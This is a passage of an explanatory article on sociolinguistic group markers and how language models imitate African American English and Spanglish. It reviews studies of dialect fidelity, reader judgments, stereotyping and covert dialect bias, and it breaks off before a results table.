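# Language models that imitate dialects and in-group speech to persuade or deceive

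## How speech marks group membership and what changes when a machine copies it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. These models mostly write English in Standard American English, the variety that American schools, offices and newspapers expect, but they also write in a dialect when asked, and sometimes without being asked. They can produce African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety that many, though not all, Black Americans speak, or Spanglish, the everyday name for the mixing of Spanish and English among bilinguals in the United States.

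A *sociolect* is a way of speaking associated with a social group. A speaker has an *in-group voice* when features of a sociolect lead listeners to take the speaker for one of their own. People used to have to grow up with such a voice or work to learn it. Now a company, a fraudster or a government can use a language model to address a community in something close to its own speech without employing any of its members. How much they gain depends on what listeners use that speech for.

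### How a vowel came to stand for an island

The textbook case of speech marking group membership comes from Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where the American linguist William Labov recorded residents in the early 1960s. Some islanders began the vowels of *right* and *now* with the mouth wide open. Others began them nearer the middle of the mouth, with something like the first sound of *about*, which linguists call centralisation. Labov (2009) describes his four-point scale in *A Life of Learning*, a lecture looking back over his career. It ran from 0 for the fully open start to 3 for the most central one. He averaged the scores, multiplied by 100, and compared islanders by how they felt about the island.

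| Attitude to the island | People | Index for the vowel of *right* | Index for the vowel of *now* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 63 | 62 |
| Neutral | 19 | 32 | 42 |
| Negative | 6 | 9 | 8 |

The index could reach 300, so even the people who loved the island averaged well under one step of the scale, which a visitor might not have noticed. Yet they scored about seven times as high as the people who disliked the island.

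Local history helps explain why feelings about the island showed up in a vowel. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Variation*, lecture notes covering the study, the Vineyard at the time had no industry, a shrinking fishing trade and high unemployment, and mainlanders were buying up houses for the summer. Some islanders wanted more tourism, while others were fiercely contemptuous of outsiders. Centralisation was rare among the oldest speakers, peaked among those aged 31 to 45, and dropped again among the youngest. Labov's explanation for the peak was that people of that age who cared less for the island had already left. Four fifteen-year-olds fit this explanation. The two who planned careers elsewhere scored between 0 and 40 for centralisation, and the two who hoped to come back after college scored between 90 and 119.

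The evidence has weaknesses. Only six people in the study disliked the island, Labov judged attitudes from the interviews, and, as MIT OpenCourseWare also notes, he gave averages without showing how much individuals varied. The mechanism is still plausible, because nobody on the Vineyard had to invent or teach a marker of membership. Both pronunciations already existed, and people who wanted to count as Vineyarders leaned towards the one that set them apart from the mainland.

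### What speakers and listeners do with the cue

Most dialects carry a penalty that the Vineyard vowel did not. Schools correct them and employers mark people down for them, yet speakers keep them. Labov explained this among working-class New Yorkers by *covert prestige*, the value that a way of speaking has for its users but that they won't admit to an interviewer. Trudgill, in *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English*, found a way to detect it. He surveyed 60 people in Norwich, England, in 1968, read words aloud to half of them in two or more pronunciations, asked which they normally used, and compared the answers with their casual speech. For the vowel of *road*, 54% of the men claimed a less standard pronunciation than they actually had, and 12% a more standard one. New Yorkers had erred the other way, with 62% of those who mostly dropped the *r* after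 a vowel reporting that they pronounced it. Only about thirty people took the Norwich test, so the exact percentages mean little, but many of the men thought their speech was less standard than it was.

Speakers also adjust their speech from one conversation to the next. The social psychologist Howard Giles's *accommodation theory* describes how people move their speech towards that of someone they like or want to please, and away from that of someone they want to keep at a distance. *Social Markers and the Evolution of Reciprocal Exchange* (Nettle and Dunbar, 1997) describes an experiment in which an aggressive English experimenter challenged Welsh speakers, who broadened their accents and even started switching into Welsh.

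Listeners usually like a speaker who adapts to them, up to a point. In 1979 Giles and Smith played English listeners a Canadian voice that adapted to them in pronunciation, speed, content, or some combination. The listeners liked each adjustment separately but found all three together patronising. Matching a listener's dialect is surely riskier than matching her speed, because it can make her wonder what kind of person the speaker thinks she is.

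The *matched-guise test* measures how a speaker's language affects listeners' judgments of him. Wallace Lambert and his colleagues developed it in Montreal in the late 1950s. They recorded four men fluent in French and English reading the same passage in both languages, then mixed these recordings with two filler voices. Listeners thought they were hearing ten different men and rated each one's personality. Since the man and the message stayed the same, any gap between his two ratings had to come from the language. Researchers have since run the test with dialects, accents and written text.

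People do not always warm to their own speech. *Thirty Years After Bill 101* (Kircher 2014) recounts that the 130 young Montrealers in Lambert's study, French speakers included, favoured the English voices on solidarity (warmth and belonging) as well as on status. By 1984, after a law had made French the main language of work and education in Quebec, French speakers rated the two languages equally on solidarity. When Kircher tested 147 young Montrealers in 2007, they seemed to know that they ought to feel attached to French, but they still gave English the warmer ratings in the matched-guise part. Nettle and Dunbar cite studies from several cultures in which people rated their own variety as friendlier and more helpful, and others in which strangers got more help when they used a variety that the helper valued. So an in-group voice often works, but it may fail with a group that has absorbed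 other people's low opinion of its speech.

Lambert hid the fact that each man spoke twice. Soukup, in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, told 123 students in Vienna that they would hear the same three people twice, each reading one text in standard Austrian German and then in dialect. The students rated all three speakers as more honest in dialect (by 0.4 to 0.7 of a point on a five-point scale), more natural, and less educated. Ratings for "trustworthy" rose for only one of the three, whose standard version had been poorly received overall, so sounding more honest apparently does not always make a speaker seem more trustworthy. Listeners reacted this way even though they knew the speaker had simply chosen a different way of talking. That bears directly on whether it helps to tell people that a dialect comes from a machine, but Soukup's speakers had both varieties natively, and she asked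 the students how a public audience would react to the speakers rather than how they felt themselves.

### Why a dialect is hard to fake, and what a model changes

None of this explains why anyone should rely on speech as evidence of membership when a liar could copy it. Nettle and Dunbar studied this problem with a computer simulation. A hundred creatures live along a line and meet at random, mostly with near neighbours. At each meeting, a creature may give up 1 unit of wealth so that the other gains 2. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each creature does best by taking and never giving. The creatures remember only the last five rounds. The rich tend to reproduce and the poor tend to die.

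When 95 creatures give to anyone they don't remember as a cheat and 5 never give, the cheats take over quickly. They keep moving on to new victims who don't yet know they cheat. The givers can stop this only if they remember about twenty rounds.

Dialect is an easier way to guard against cheats. In a simple model, each creature has a string of six numbers as its "dialect" and gives only to creatures that match it on at least five. It copies the dialect of whoever gives to it, and at each exchange there is a 1% chance that one of its numbers changes at random. Local dialects form on their own, and cheats end up with the wrong numbers. If a generation lasts at least 1,000 rounds, cheats cannot invade the population.

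Adding five mimics, which never give but copy the dialect of anyone who gives to them, is enough to displace the dialect-users. Dialect-users can defend themselves by changing their dialect faster. A mimic that has exploited someone must wait until the victim forgets before trying again, and if the victim's dialect has changed by then, the mimic's copy no longer matches. But the chance of change has to rise from 1% to about 50% per exchange before the mimics never win, and people could not change their speech that quickly and still understand each other.

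In the simulation, a marker of group membership that anyone can copy easily is close to useless. Nettle and Dunbar think human speech avoids this problem because it is relatively hard to fake, and *The Evolution of Tag-Based Cooperation in Humans* (Cohen, 2012) explains why. Children pick up the local accent without effort, but adults need long immersion among its speakers, so the accent is of little use to someone who plans to cheat the group and move on. In *Pygmalion*, the opening example in Kerswill's *Language and social class*, Eliza Doolittle needs a phonetics professor to train her out of her Cockney. Listeners are also good at recognizing accents from their own area. In one experiment that Cohen cites, British listeners told three British accents apart with 83% accuracy, against 56% for Americans. Some skilled imitators fool people in laboratory tests, though native speakers of the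 accent are much harder to fool.

Whether any of this drove human evolution is a separate dispute. Dediu and Dingemanse (2012) doubt that subtle accent differences mattered much in small, mobile early societies, where other cues would have been more obvious. Others hold that group markers serve mainly to help people find partners who share their norms, and that speech is too easy to produce to guarantee honesty. *Signals of belonging* (Macanovic et al., 2024) presents a model in which groups of all sizes easily develop norms of sending identity signals that require no sacrifice. If that is right, groups will keep relying on markers that impostors can easily copy.

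None of these disputes touches the narrower claim that a language model attacks: today, an outsider finds it expensive to sound like a member.

That claim was always weaker for writing. Cohen concedes that anyone can pick up new words and dialect expressions, and bases the claim on pronunciation, which text leaves out. Typed language can still mark group membership. In *An experimental study of social selection and frequency of interaction*, Roberts had people play an anonymous economic game over a chat program in an invented "alien" language, and players who dealt with their team-mates often enough could identify themselves by linguistic cues. In ordinary life, the work of imitating a written dialect protected it. An outsider had to learn the grammar of AAE, or where a bilingual would and would not switch languages, and then write every message by hand.

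A model removes both costs. Its developer pays once to teach it the dialect for all later users, and each further message costs almost nothing. A model can also use many dialects, whereas the simulated mimics could hold only one at a time and got nothing from speakers of any other. Models can also associate a dialect with the people who speak it. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 Dutch people and a range of language models on Straattaal, an urban youth variety that mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Both the people and the models linked it to people with a migration background, and the larger and newer models linked it more strongly.

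Suppose a forum has 100 messages in a fluent local dialect, 98 written by members of the community and 2 by outsiders. A reader who trusts the dialect as a sign of membership is right 98% of the time. If a program then adds 100 messages in passable dialect, that reader is right only 49% of the time. Strangers now have good reason to doubt the real members, who write just as they did before, and this harms those members even if no reader is ever deceived. The size of the harm in practice depends on how good the imitation is, which is an empirical question.

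### Crossing and mocking

The effort of imitating a group's speech has never been the only thing that discourages outsiders from using it, because listeners also object. The British sociolinguist Ben Rampton, in *Crossing* (1995), studied teenagers from Panjabi, Caribbean and white English families in a town in the English Midlands. He used the term *crossing* for speaking a variety that people generally take to belong to somebody else. The teenagers did this a lot, but mostly in games, jokes, music and ritual insults, where nobody would mistake it for a claim to belong. White and Panjabi teenagers who liked to use Creole tended to hold back in front of Black friends. Permission depended on friendship and the occasion, and the speakers knew roughly when they had it.

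In the 1990s, the American anthropologist Jane Hill wrote about "Mock Spanish", the habit among white Americans of saying things like *no problemo* and *el cheapo*. The speakers think of themselves as easygoing and funny. Hill argued that the joke only works for a listener who already sees Spanish speakers as lazy, cheap or disreputable, so every use indirectly spreads that stereotype. She also pointed out that white speakers can mangle Spanish in public and nobody minds, while the same public listens hard for mistakes and accents in the English of Latinos.

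A chatbot has no friends in the group to give it permission to use their dialect, and it cannot sense when its attempt has caused an awkward silence. Readers hear a poor or exaggerated imitation as the kind of mockery Hill describes. A better imitation offends less but makes deception easier, because readers who cannot tell that a machine is writing take it for a member and do not challenge it as they normally would an outsider.

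### Four things a machine can do with a dialect

Arguments about whether such imitation is deceptive tend to run together four acts that deserve different answers.

The most innocent case is a model using a dialect on request, as when a novelist asks for dialogue in AAE or a bilingual user tells a chatbot to answer in Spanglish. The person who asked knows a machine is writing. If that person then posts the result as their own, they are the one deceiving people.

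A chatbot may also adopt a dialect unasked, for example by drifting into AAE because the user wrote in it. This resembles the accommodation that Giles studied, which people do to each other without thinking. A user who knows that she is talking to a chatbot may feel patronised, though she will not believe that it is Black.

*Implied membership* means using a group's speech without saying that one belongs to the group, as when an unlabelled social media account comments on local politics in fluent Spanglish. *Claimed membership* means stating outright that one belongs, as when a program writes "as a Black woman, I". Such a claim is false when a machine makes it, and it is deceptive by any definition unless the reader has knowingly agreed to fiction or role-play.

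The main dispute is whether implying group membership counts as deception. The argument for calling it deception is that the reader ends up with the same false belief as if the program had lied about being a member, and that somebody often chose the voice for that reason. Similarly, a man who wears a police uniform to get into a house can deceive the people inside without saying he is an officer.

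Dialect is a less reliable sign of group membership than a uniform. Nobody issues it, many Black Americans do not speak AAE, and some people who do speak it are not Black. Every sentence is also in some variety, so if fluent AAE implies a Black writer, Standard American English presumably implies a particular kind of writer too, yet hardly anyone accuses a chatbot of impersonation for using it. I think the uniform comparison holds only when the implied belief would change what the reader does and whoever runs the program chose the voice for that reason. A campaign that wants voters to think a neighbour is talking meets both conditions. A customer service bot that adopts the customer's dialect because its training made that likely may meet only the first. Whether it deceives anyone then depends on whether deception requires an intention or only a false belief that somebody benefits from.

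Disclosure, meaning telling people that they are dealing with a machine, mostly solves the problem for those who think the wrong lies in the false belief. It does less for those who object to the influence itself, since Soukup's students knew what they were hearing and still rated the dialect as more honest. A flat ban on machine dialect would satisfy both groups, but a chatbot would then answer every AAE speaker in the standard variety, regardless of what the speaker asked for.

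## African American English written by models

A model that imitates AAE has to copy its grammar as well as its vocabulary. Pullum described much of that grammar in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, a reply to the newspapers that ridiculed the school board of Oakland, California, in 1996 for taking its Black pupils' home speech seriously. AAE has its own rules, which an outsider can break, though Pullum wrote that most English speakers think it is ordinary English plus slang and errors.

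### Rules an imitator can break

*Habitual be* is the plain form *be*, used to show that something happens again and again. *Sue be singing* means that Sue usually sings, while someone who can hear her singing right now would say *Sue singing* or *Sue is singing*. In the *Survey chapter* on AAE in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures, the linguist Lisa Green contrasts two sentences. *Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands* is good AAE because it means that churches generally put them there. *The baptismal pool be behind the choir stands* is wrong because a single pool stays in one place. An imitator who thinks *be* is just a Black way of saying *is* will write sentences like the second one.

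The *copula* is the verb *be* in its linking or helping role, as in *she is a teacher* or *she is running*. AAE speakers can drop it and say *She a teacher*, which linguists call a *null copula*, but Pullum gives ten contexts in which it has to stay.

| The copula stays when it is | Example |
|---|---|
| Stressed | There already *is* one! |
| At the end of a phrase | Couldn't nobody say what color he *is* |
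| The stressed *been* that marks a long-standing state | She *BEEN* married (she has been married for a long time) |
| Negated as *ain't* | I *ain't* no fool |
| The bare form, after *to* or in a command | You got to *be* strong |
| Habitual *be* | He *be* singin' |
| In the past tense | I *was* cool |
| First person singular | I*'m* all right |
| At the start of a question | *Is* that you? |
| In a tag at the end of a sentence | I don't think you ready, *are* you? |

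The only forms of the copula that AAE speakers drop are the unstressed present-tense *is* and *are*. Rickford (1991), in *Rappin on the Copula Coffin*, reported that nearly all researchers agree on this. Standard American English offers a rough guide to where the verb can be dropped, because its speakers shorten the copula in many of the same places. For example, nobody shortens *he is* to *he's* in *I don't know what color he is*, and AAE speakers don't drop the *is* there either. *I'm* and *it's* are exceptions, because everybody shortens the verb in them but AAE speakers almost always keep it. Green, in *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*, accepts both *She a teacher* and *She is a teacher*, so dropping the verb is optional.

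*Negative concord* means marking a single negation on several words, as in *I don't never have no problems*. Many vernacular varieties of American English do this within a clause, so it is weaker evidence of a writer's identity than habitual *be*. According to ORAAL, the University of Oregon's online resource on African American language, AAE speakers can also do it across clauses, as in *I wasn't sure that nothing wasn't going to come up*. *Ain't* also has a wider range of uses in AAE, where *He ain't leave* means "He didn't leave."

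Most of these features are optional, so a writer can obey every rule and still sound wrong by using them too often or too rarely. One way to measure this is the *feature rate*, the share of sentences that contain a given feature. Another is to ask people who know the dialect to judge the writing. The two methods have produced quite different results about how well models do.

### What Black readers thought

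Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed readers about passages that opened with real text and continued with either the speaker's own words or text generated by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. The African American English (AAE) openings came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of transcribed interviews with Black Americans, and from a collection of tweets. The Standard American English openings, used for comparison, came from National Public Radio interviews. The researchers instructed the models to write in the matching variety and gave them two to five real examples of it.

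The readers were 228 Black American adults who knew AAE. They gave 8,654 judgments on 1,357 passages without knowing which ones a machine had written. For each passage, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Source of the opening | Human | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text contains AAE features | Interviews | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
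| | Tweets | −0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| It sounds like something a Black American would say | Interviews | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | Tweets | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| It sounds like someone mocking AAE | Interviews | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| | Tweets | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14 | −0.20 |

On average, the readers rated all three models' text as more Black-sounding than the words of real people. Each average comes from only about 120 ratings, and the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o mini in the interviews and for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral in the tweets.

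Only Llama 3's tweets rated badly on average. Readers leaned slightly towards calling them mockery, and were close to neutral (−0.07) on whether such a text from a chatbot would offend them, compared with −0.96 for the real tweets. Some passages were bad even where the average ratings were good. One Mixtral continuation of an interview spelled *was* as *wuz* and *to* as *tuh*, and a reader gave it the strongest possible rating for mockery. Nearly every American pronounces *was* as *wuz*, so the respelling doesn't indicate the speaker's accent and only makes the speaker look uneducated.

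The human texts were a weak baseline, which makes the models look better. Transcribed speech reads awkwardly, and the CORAAL transcripts included marks for things like laughter. Readers rated the real interview passages 0.35 for coherence and GPT-4o mini's 0.80. The real tweets were an even weaker baseline. Readers saw no more AAE in them (−0.57) than in the public radio interviews (−0.55), and thought the radio guests sounded more like Black Americans. The tweet collection may contain little AAE, or the end of a tweet may give readers too little to judge by, but in either case a model can easily outscore the tweets.

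No one asked the readers whether a Black person had written the text. A reader could agree that it was "something a Black American would say," which is a judgment of style, and still suspect that a machine wrote it.

### What the feature counts show

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, used programs rather than human readers to detect seven features of AAE. They ran the programs on 109,234 sentences from 272 CORAAL interviews and 133,288 sentences of tweets, then on text from GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 and a small version of Llama 3. Each model wrote a large batch of tweets and 1,000 long interviews, in which it played an African American man or woman from a particular city telling a life story. The table gives the number of sentences per 10,000 that contained a feature.

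| Feature | Text | Human | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | Interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| | Tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Habitual *be* | Interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| | Tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| *Ain't* | Interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| | Tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |

In the interviews, all three models used far less negative concord and habitual *be* than real speakers. GPT-4o mini used *ain't* in only about seven of its 97,874 sentences, while Gemma 2 and Llama 3 overused it. The tweets came closer to human rates, though some features were still too common and others too rare. GPT-4o mini used habitual *be* twice as often as people did, and Llama 3 used *ain't* in nearly one sentence in eleven. Overuse like this would explain why Sandoval and colleagues' readers heard mockery in tweets by a larger version of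 Llama 3, but nobody has counted the features in those tweets.

The models also put the features in different places than human speakers did. CORAAL speakers, for instance, used habitual *be* after *everybody* and *people*, but none of the models did in the interviews.

Some of these counts are less reliable than they look, because high accuracy is weak evidence that a detector can find a rare feature. Dunlap and McCoy's detectors all scored at least 96% accuracy on a small hand-labelled sample. But if negative concord occurs in about 5% of sentences, a program that never detects it will still be right about 95% of the time.

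The detector's count of null copulas (missing forms of *be*) is the clearest problem. It found that GPT-4o mini dropped the copula in 633 of every 10,000 interview sentences, compared with 355 for real speakers. That would be strange for a model that hardly ever wrote *ain't*. *Him* and *me* are among the ten most common "subjects" of a missing copula in the human interviews, so the detector was probably counting phrases like *made me happy*, where Standard American English has no copula either.

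Dunlap and McCoy also checked whether the human rates were stable by drawing ten random samples of 2,000 sentences from the interviews. In all ten, *ain't* appeared almost as often as negative concord, but in the main count negative concord was six times as common, so one of the two results must be wrong. The gap between 515 and 23 is large enough to remain even if the counts contain a good deal of error, but the smaller differences may not be.

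### What models do when nobody mentions dialect

De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested whether a model picks up AAE from the conversation alone. They took 100 five-turn excerpts from CORAAL, using only interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well, because people tend to speak more formally to strangers. The model had to write the sixth turn from the five real turns, the identity of the next speaker, and a one-line summary of what that speaker should convey. The prompt did not mention dialect or include examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4.1 mini each wrote 50 versions of every sixth turn, for 5,000 turns per set-up.

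A separate program then looked for five features: habitual *be*, the dropped copula, negative concord, a missing *-s* on verbs (*when he come down here*), and *is* or *was* with a plural subject. It found at least one of them in 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's turns, 7.1% of Gemini's turns without reasoning and 5.0% with reasoning, compared with 14% of the real sixth turns. The same models could usually identify AAE features when asked, so an inability to recognize the dialect doesn't explain the shortfall.

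The human figure comes from only 100 turns, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 22%, so the models may have fallen slightly or far short of it. The summaries were in Standard American English, which probably made the models more likely to use it. In 37 of the excerpts, the real turns contained none of the five features either, so continuing in Standard American English might be good accommodation there.

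The AAE that did appear was concentrated in a few conversations, evidently because most contexts do not trigger the dialect. With reasoning on, Gemini used an AAE feature in 37 of the 100 conversations, typically in 2 of its 50 attempts at each. In a handful of conversations, though, 46 or more of the 50 attempts contained one.

A larger test on tweets also found that models favour Standard American English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) cut tweets by AAE speakers in two and compared the probability a model gave the real ending with the probability it gave a Standard American English version. After *But I ain't doing no dishes*, five of six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and alter) gave *I'm going to stay in my room* a higher probability than *Imma stay in my room*. All six favoured the standard versions overall,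 most strongly in sentences with constructions such as negative concord. That fits the interviews by GPT-4o mini, whose largest shortfall was in negative concord.

However, another model had written the standard English endings, while the AAE endings were real tweets, so some of the preference may be for tidy model-written text over the way people type.

The usual explanation for the default is that models see little AAE in training and then learn to avoid it. AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to figures collected in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). The filters developers use to clean the data remove a disproportionate amount of AAE. Later in training, a reward model scores the language model's answers to teach it which ones people like, and reward models tend to give lower scores to text in AAE.

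An open-weight model's default towards standard English is fairly easy to shift. Wu and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's internal activity on AAE sentences and on matching standard ones, then added that difference at four of the model's layers while it ran. This moved the model towards AAE about twice as far as the best alternative they tried, with no retraining, so the models had evidently learned more of the dialect than they normally use.

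### Why the ratings and the counts disagree

Readers gave GPT-4o mini's interview passages 1.18 for containing AAE features, the highest score in the study, but Dunlap and McCoy's feature count showed almost no *ain't* and very little negative concord in the model's interviews.

The prompts must explain much of the difference. Sandoval and colleagues named the dialect, supplied real examples of it, and had the model continue a real person's sentence. When they gave the instruction without examples, all three models ignored it, refused, or wrote something that didn't fit the conversation. Giving a model its own earlier answers helped a little, and real interview excerpts worked best.

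Dunlap and McCoy gave no examples in their prompts. They describe the prompts as asking for AAE, but the interview prompt as printed asks only for an African American speaker who talks naturally. The tweet prompt names the dialect, and GPT-4o mini's rate of negative concord was nine times higher in the tweets than in the interviews. The switch from life stories to tweets may account for part of the difference. De Timmerman and colleagues gave no instruction about dialect and got mostly Standard American English.

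Someone who wants to pass as a member of a Black online community would naturally use the same method as Sandoval and colleagues, with the community's public posts as the examples. Models' default to standard English therefore protects the community very little against deliberate imitation, though it explains why an AAE speaker who chats with a model will usually get standard English back.

The counting programs also counted just a few grammatical constructions, while readers could respond to anything in a passage, including a spelling like *tryna*, a *Girl* at the start of a sentence, a *you feel me?* at the end, or the subject of the story. A passage can contain many of these cues but little AAE grammar.

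Readers also compare a text with their idea of Black speech, but real Black speech often contains few of the features they expect. In De Timmerman and colleagues' sample, 86 of 100 real turns had none of the five features. A single real turn will therefore usually show nothing distinctive, whereas a model told to write AAE will put something distinctive into nearly every passage. In one short text, the imitation can easily look more authentic than the original. Sandoval and colleagues raise the possibility that the models exaggerated the dialect. This adds to the worry about crowded forums, where real members may come to look less genuine than their imitators as well as being harder to tell apart from them.

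All these readers were Black Americans who knew the dialect, so the explanation does not depend on readers being unfamiliar with it. It is still an inference, because nobody has had readers judge a set of passages and also counted the dialect features in them, though doing so would be inexpensive.

The models in all three tests were small, old, or both. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral date from 2023 and 2024, and De Timmerman and colleagues used the smaller models that Google and OpenAI offered in 2025. No one appears to have published a test of AAE written by the leading models of late 2026.

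Newer models should be better at writing AAE when instructed to, especially if given examples, but their default behavior is harder to predict. Turning on reasoning made Gemini produce less AAE, and the strongest current models rely heavily on reasoning. More capable models also do not reliably stereotype less. In 2024, Eve Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on text by native speakers of ten varieties of English. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), GPT-4 understood the speakers better, but its rate of stereotyping was 18 percentage points higher.

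### The stereotypes that come with the voice

Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews written by each model. The life stories repeatedly featured a father who *wasn't always around*, drug dealers on the corner, a tough neighbourhood, and an escape through basketball or the army. Some expressed pride in Black history or told of mentoring younger people. Stories by the same model were very similar and even repeated phrases. The tone was oddly cheerful. On a scale from −1 to +1, an automatic measure of sentiment averaged 0.26 for GPT-4o mini's sentences and 0.135 for those of real speakers. Ten interviews per model is a small sample, and Dunlap and McCoy did not ask for life stories from speakers of other races, so it is unclear how much of the melodrama would appear in any life story these models write. Still, the hardships the models chose closely match old stereotypes.

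The best-known evidence that models attach such stereotypes to the dialect itself comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise test, which Lambert had used on French and English voices, to prompts that never mentioned race. In the strictest version, they wrote the same message in AAE and in Standard American English, put each in a prompt about its speaker, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to various adjectives. A typical pair began *I be so happy when I wake up* and *I am so happy when I wake up*.

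Across 12 models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives that models associated with AAE were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in surveys of Americans between 1933 and 2012. For the older models, the top five included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. When the prompt named African Americans, the models gave mostly favourable adjectives. Training on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people approve of, widened this gap because it made what models said about race more favourable without changing how they responded to dialect. Habitual *be*, the dropped copula and *ain't* each triggered the stereotypes separately, and text with more AAE features triggered them more strongly.

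The same reaction affected the models' decisions. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a single statement, the models convicted AAE speakers 68.7% of the time and standard English speakers 62.1%, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. In a hypothetical murder case, they sentenced AAE speakers to death 27.7% of the time and standard English speakers 22.8%.

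Hofmann and colleagues tested models that are now old, but later work has found the same pattern in newer ones. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models on judgments about tenants, neighbours and roommates, and all ten linked AAE to more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Pidgin was judged even more negatively. Nigerian Standard English, which has prestige in Nigeria, was judged more favourably than Standard American English for tenants but less favourably for roommates. Bias against Black speakers alone would not produce that result, so the models also seem to respond to how respectable a variety is.

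In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models gave the African American English versions worse ratings when they rated each tweet alone, and even worse ratings when they saw both versions together, as they would when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias.

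*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina et al., 2026), the one recent check on a Claude model, used only 15 pairs of sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose *lazy* to describe the writer 10 times when the sentence was in AAE and 3 times when it was in the standard version. The exact counts mean little, because several of the pairs differ by little more than a dropped *g* and one "standard" sentence contains *ain't*.

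These experiments had models judge a speaker, but imitation requires them to write as one. The same associations may drive both behaviours, and GPT-4o mini marked down AAE writers in one study and invented hard lives for Black narrators in another. But Dunlap and McCoy named the narrator's race in every interview prompt, so their stories cannot show what the dialect alone would bring out. The stories described stereotypical hardships in an uplifting tone, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that has learned to be complimentary about Black people without losing the older associations.

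People running fake members of a community may find the biography harder to get right than the grammar. Sandoval and colleagues gave Llama 3 the start of an interview in which a woman was talking about a school and a rental house, and the model had her say, *We came from nothing*. A Black reader gave that passage the strongest possible rating for mockery. An operator can supply better details by hand, but that takes some of the labour the model was supposed to save.

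## Spanglish written by models

Spanglish is easier for a model to write than AAE in one respect, because the model already writes good English and good Spanish. The hard part is *code-switching*, alternating between two languages or varieties within a conversation or a sentence. Linguists have treated code-switching as systematic for decades, as Valdés Kroff, Guzzardo Tamargo and Dussias point out, though scholars once dismissed it as haphazard or as a sign that the speaker had mastered neither language. Because it is systematic, an outsider can get it wrong.

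### Where a sentence can change language

The best-known rule is the *equivalence constraint*, which the linguist Shana Poplack proposed in 1980. According to Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Code-switching*, it holds that speakers tend to switch at points where the word order of the two languages coincides. Take one sentence in both languages:

| | Main clause | Purpose clause |
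|---|---|---|
| English | I told him that | so he would bring it |
| Spanish | Le dije eso | para que lo trajera |

The two clauses come in the same order in both languages, so a bilingual can switch languages between them and say *I told him that para que lo trajera*. Within the main clause, English puts *him* after the verb, while Spanish puts *le* before it. *I told le that* is therefore unacceptable because it breaks Spanish word order, and so is *I le told that*, which breaks English word order.

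Real speakers can switch often without breaking the rule. One of Poplack's examples begins *Why make everybody sentarse atrás pa' que everybody has to move* (*sentarse atrás pa' que* means "sit at the back so that"). The speaker switches languages twice, each time at a point where English and Spanish would put the next phrase in the same place.

A second pattern is that bilinguals who put an English noun after a Spanish article mostly use the masculine article, whatever the gender of the Spanish word. "Fork" is masculine in Spanish (*el tenedor*) and "spoon" is feminine (*la cuchara*). *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025) describes *el spoon* as common, *la spoon* as possible but uncommon, and *la fork* as something bilinguals do not say. In one of its experiments, bilinguals chatting with a program produced 106 of these mixed phrases without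 prompting. The article was masculine in 89 of them, and only one was of the *la fork* type. Someone who learned Spanish at school would probably make the mistake of changing *el spoon* to *la spoon*.

Linguists still disagree about how switching between languages works. Some hold that one language supplies the grammatical frame and the other only fills slots in it. Others think only the grammars of the two languages restrict switching. Doğruöz and colleagues also warn against reading much into a single foreign word, since anyone can say *This is a good baile!* after learning the Spanish for "dance party".

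### How bilingual judges rate the models

In *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text*, Heredia, Labaka and colleagues (2025) compared Spanglish written by models with Spanglish written by bilingual people. They translated the bilingual writers' sentences into English and had five systems turn the English back into Spanglish. Fourteen judges then compared two versions at a time and picked the better one, without seeing the English or knowing who or what had written either version. Each of the 210 sentences had six versions, including the human original, and judging every pair took 3,150 comparisons.

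GPT-4o and a large Llama 3.3 worked from a prompt with five examples. The researchers had trained the other three systems, two versions of a small Llama 3 and a translation program called NLLB, on about 10,700 pairs of English and Spanglish sentences. The table gives the share of its contests that each system won, counting a tie as half a win.

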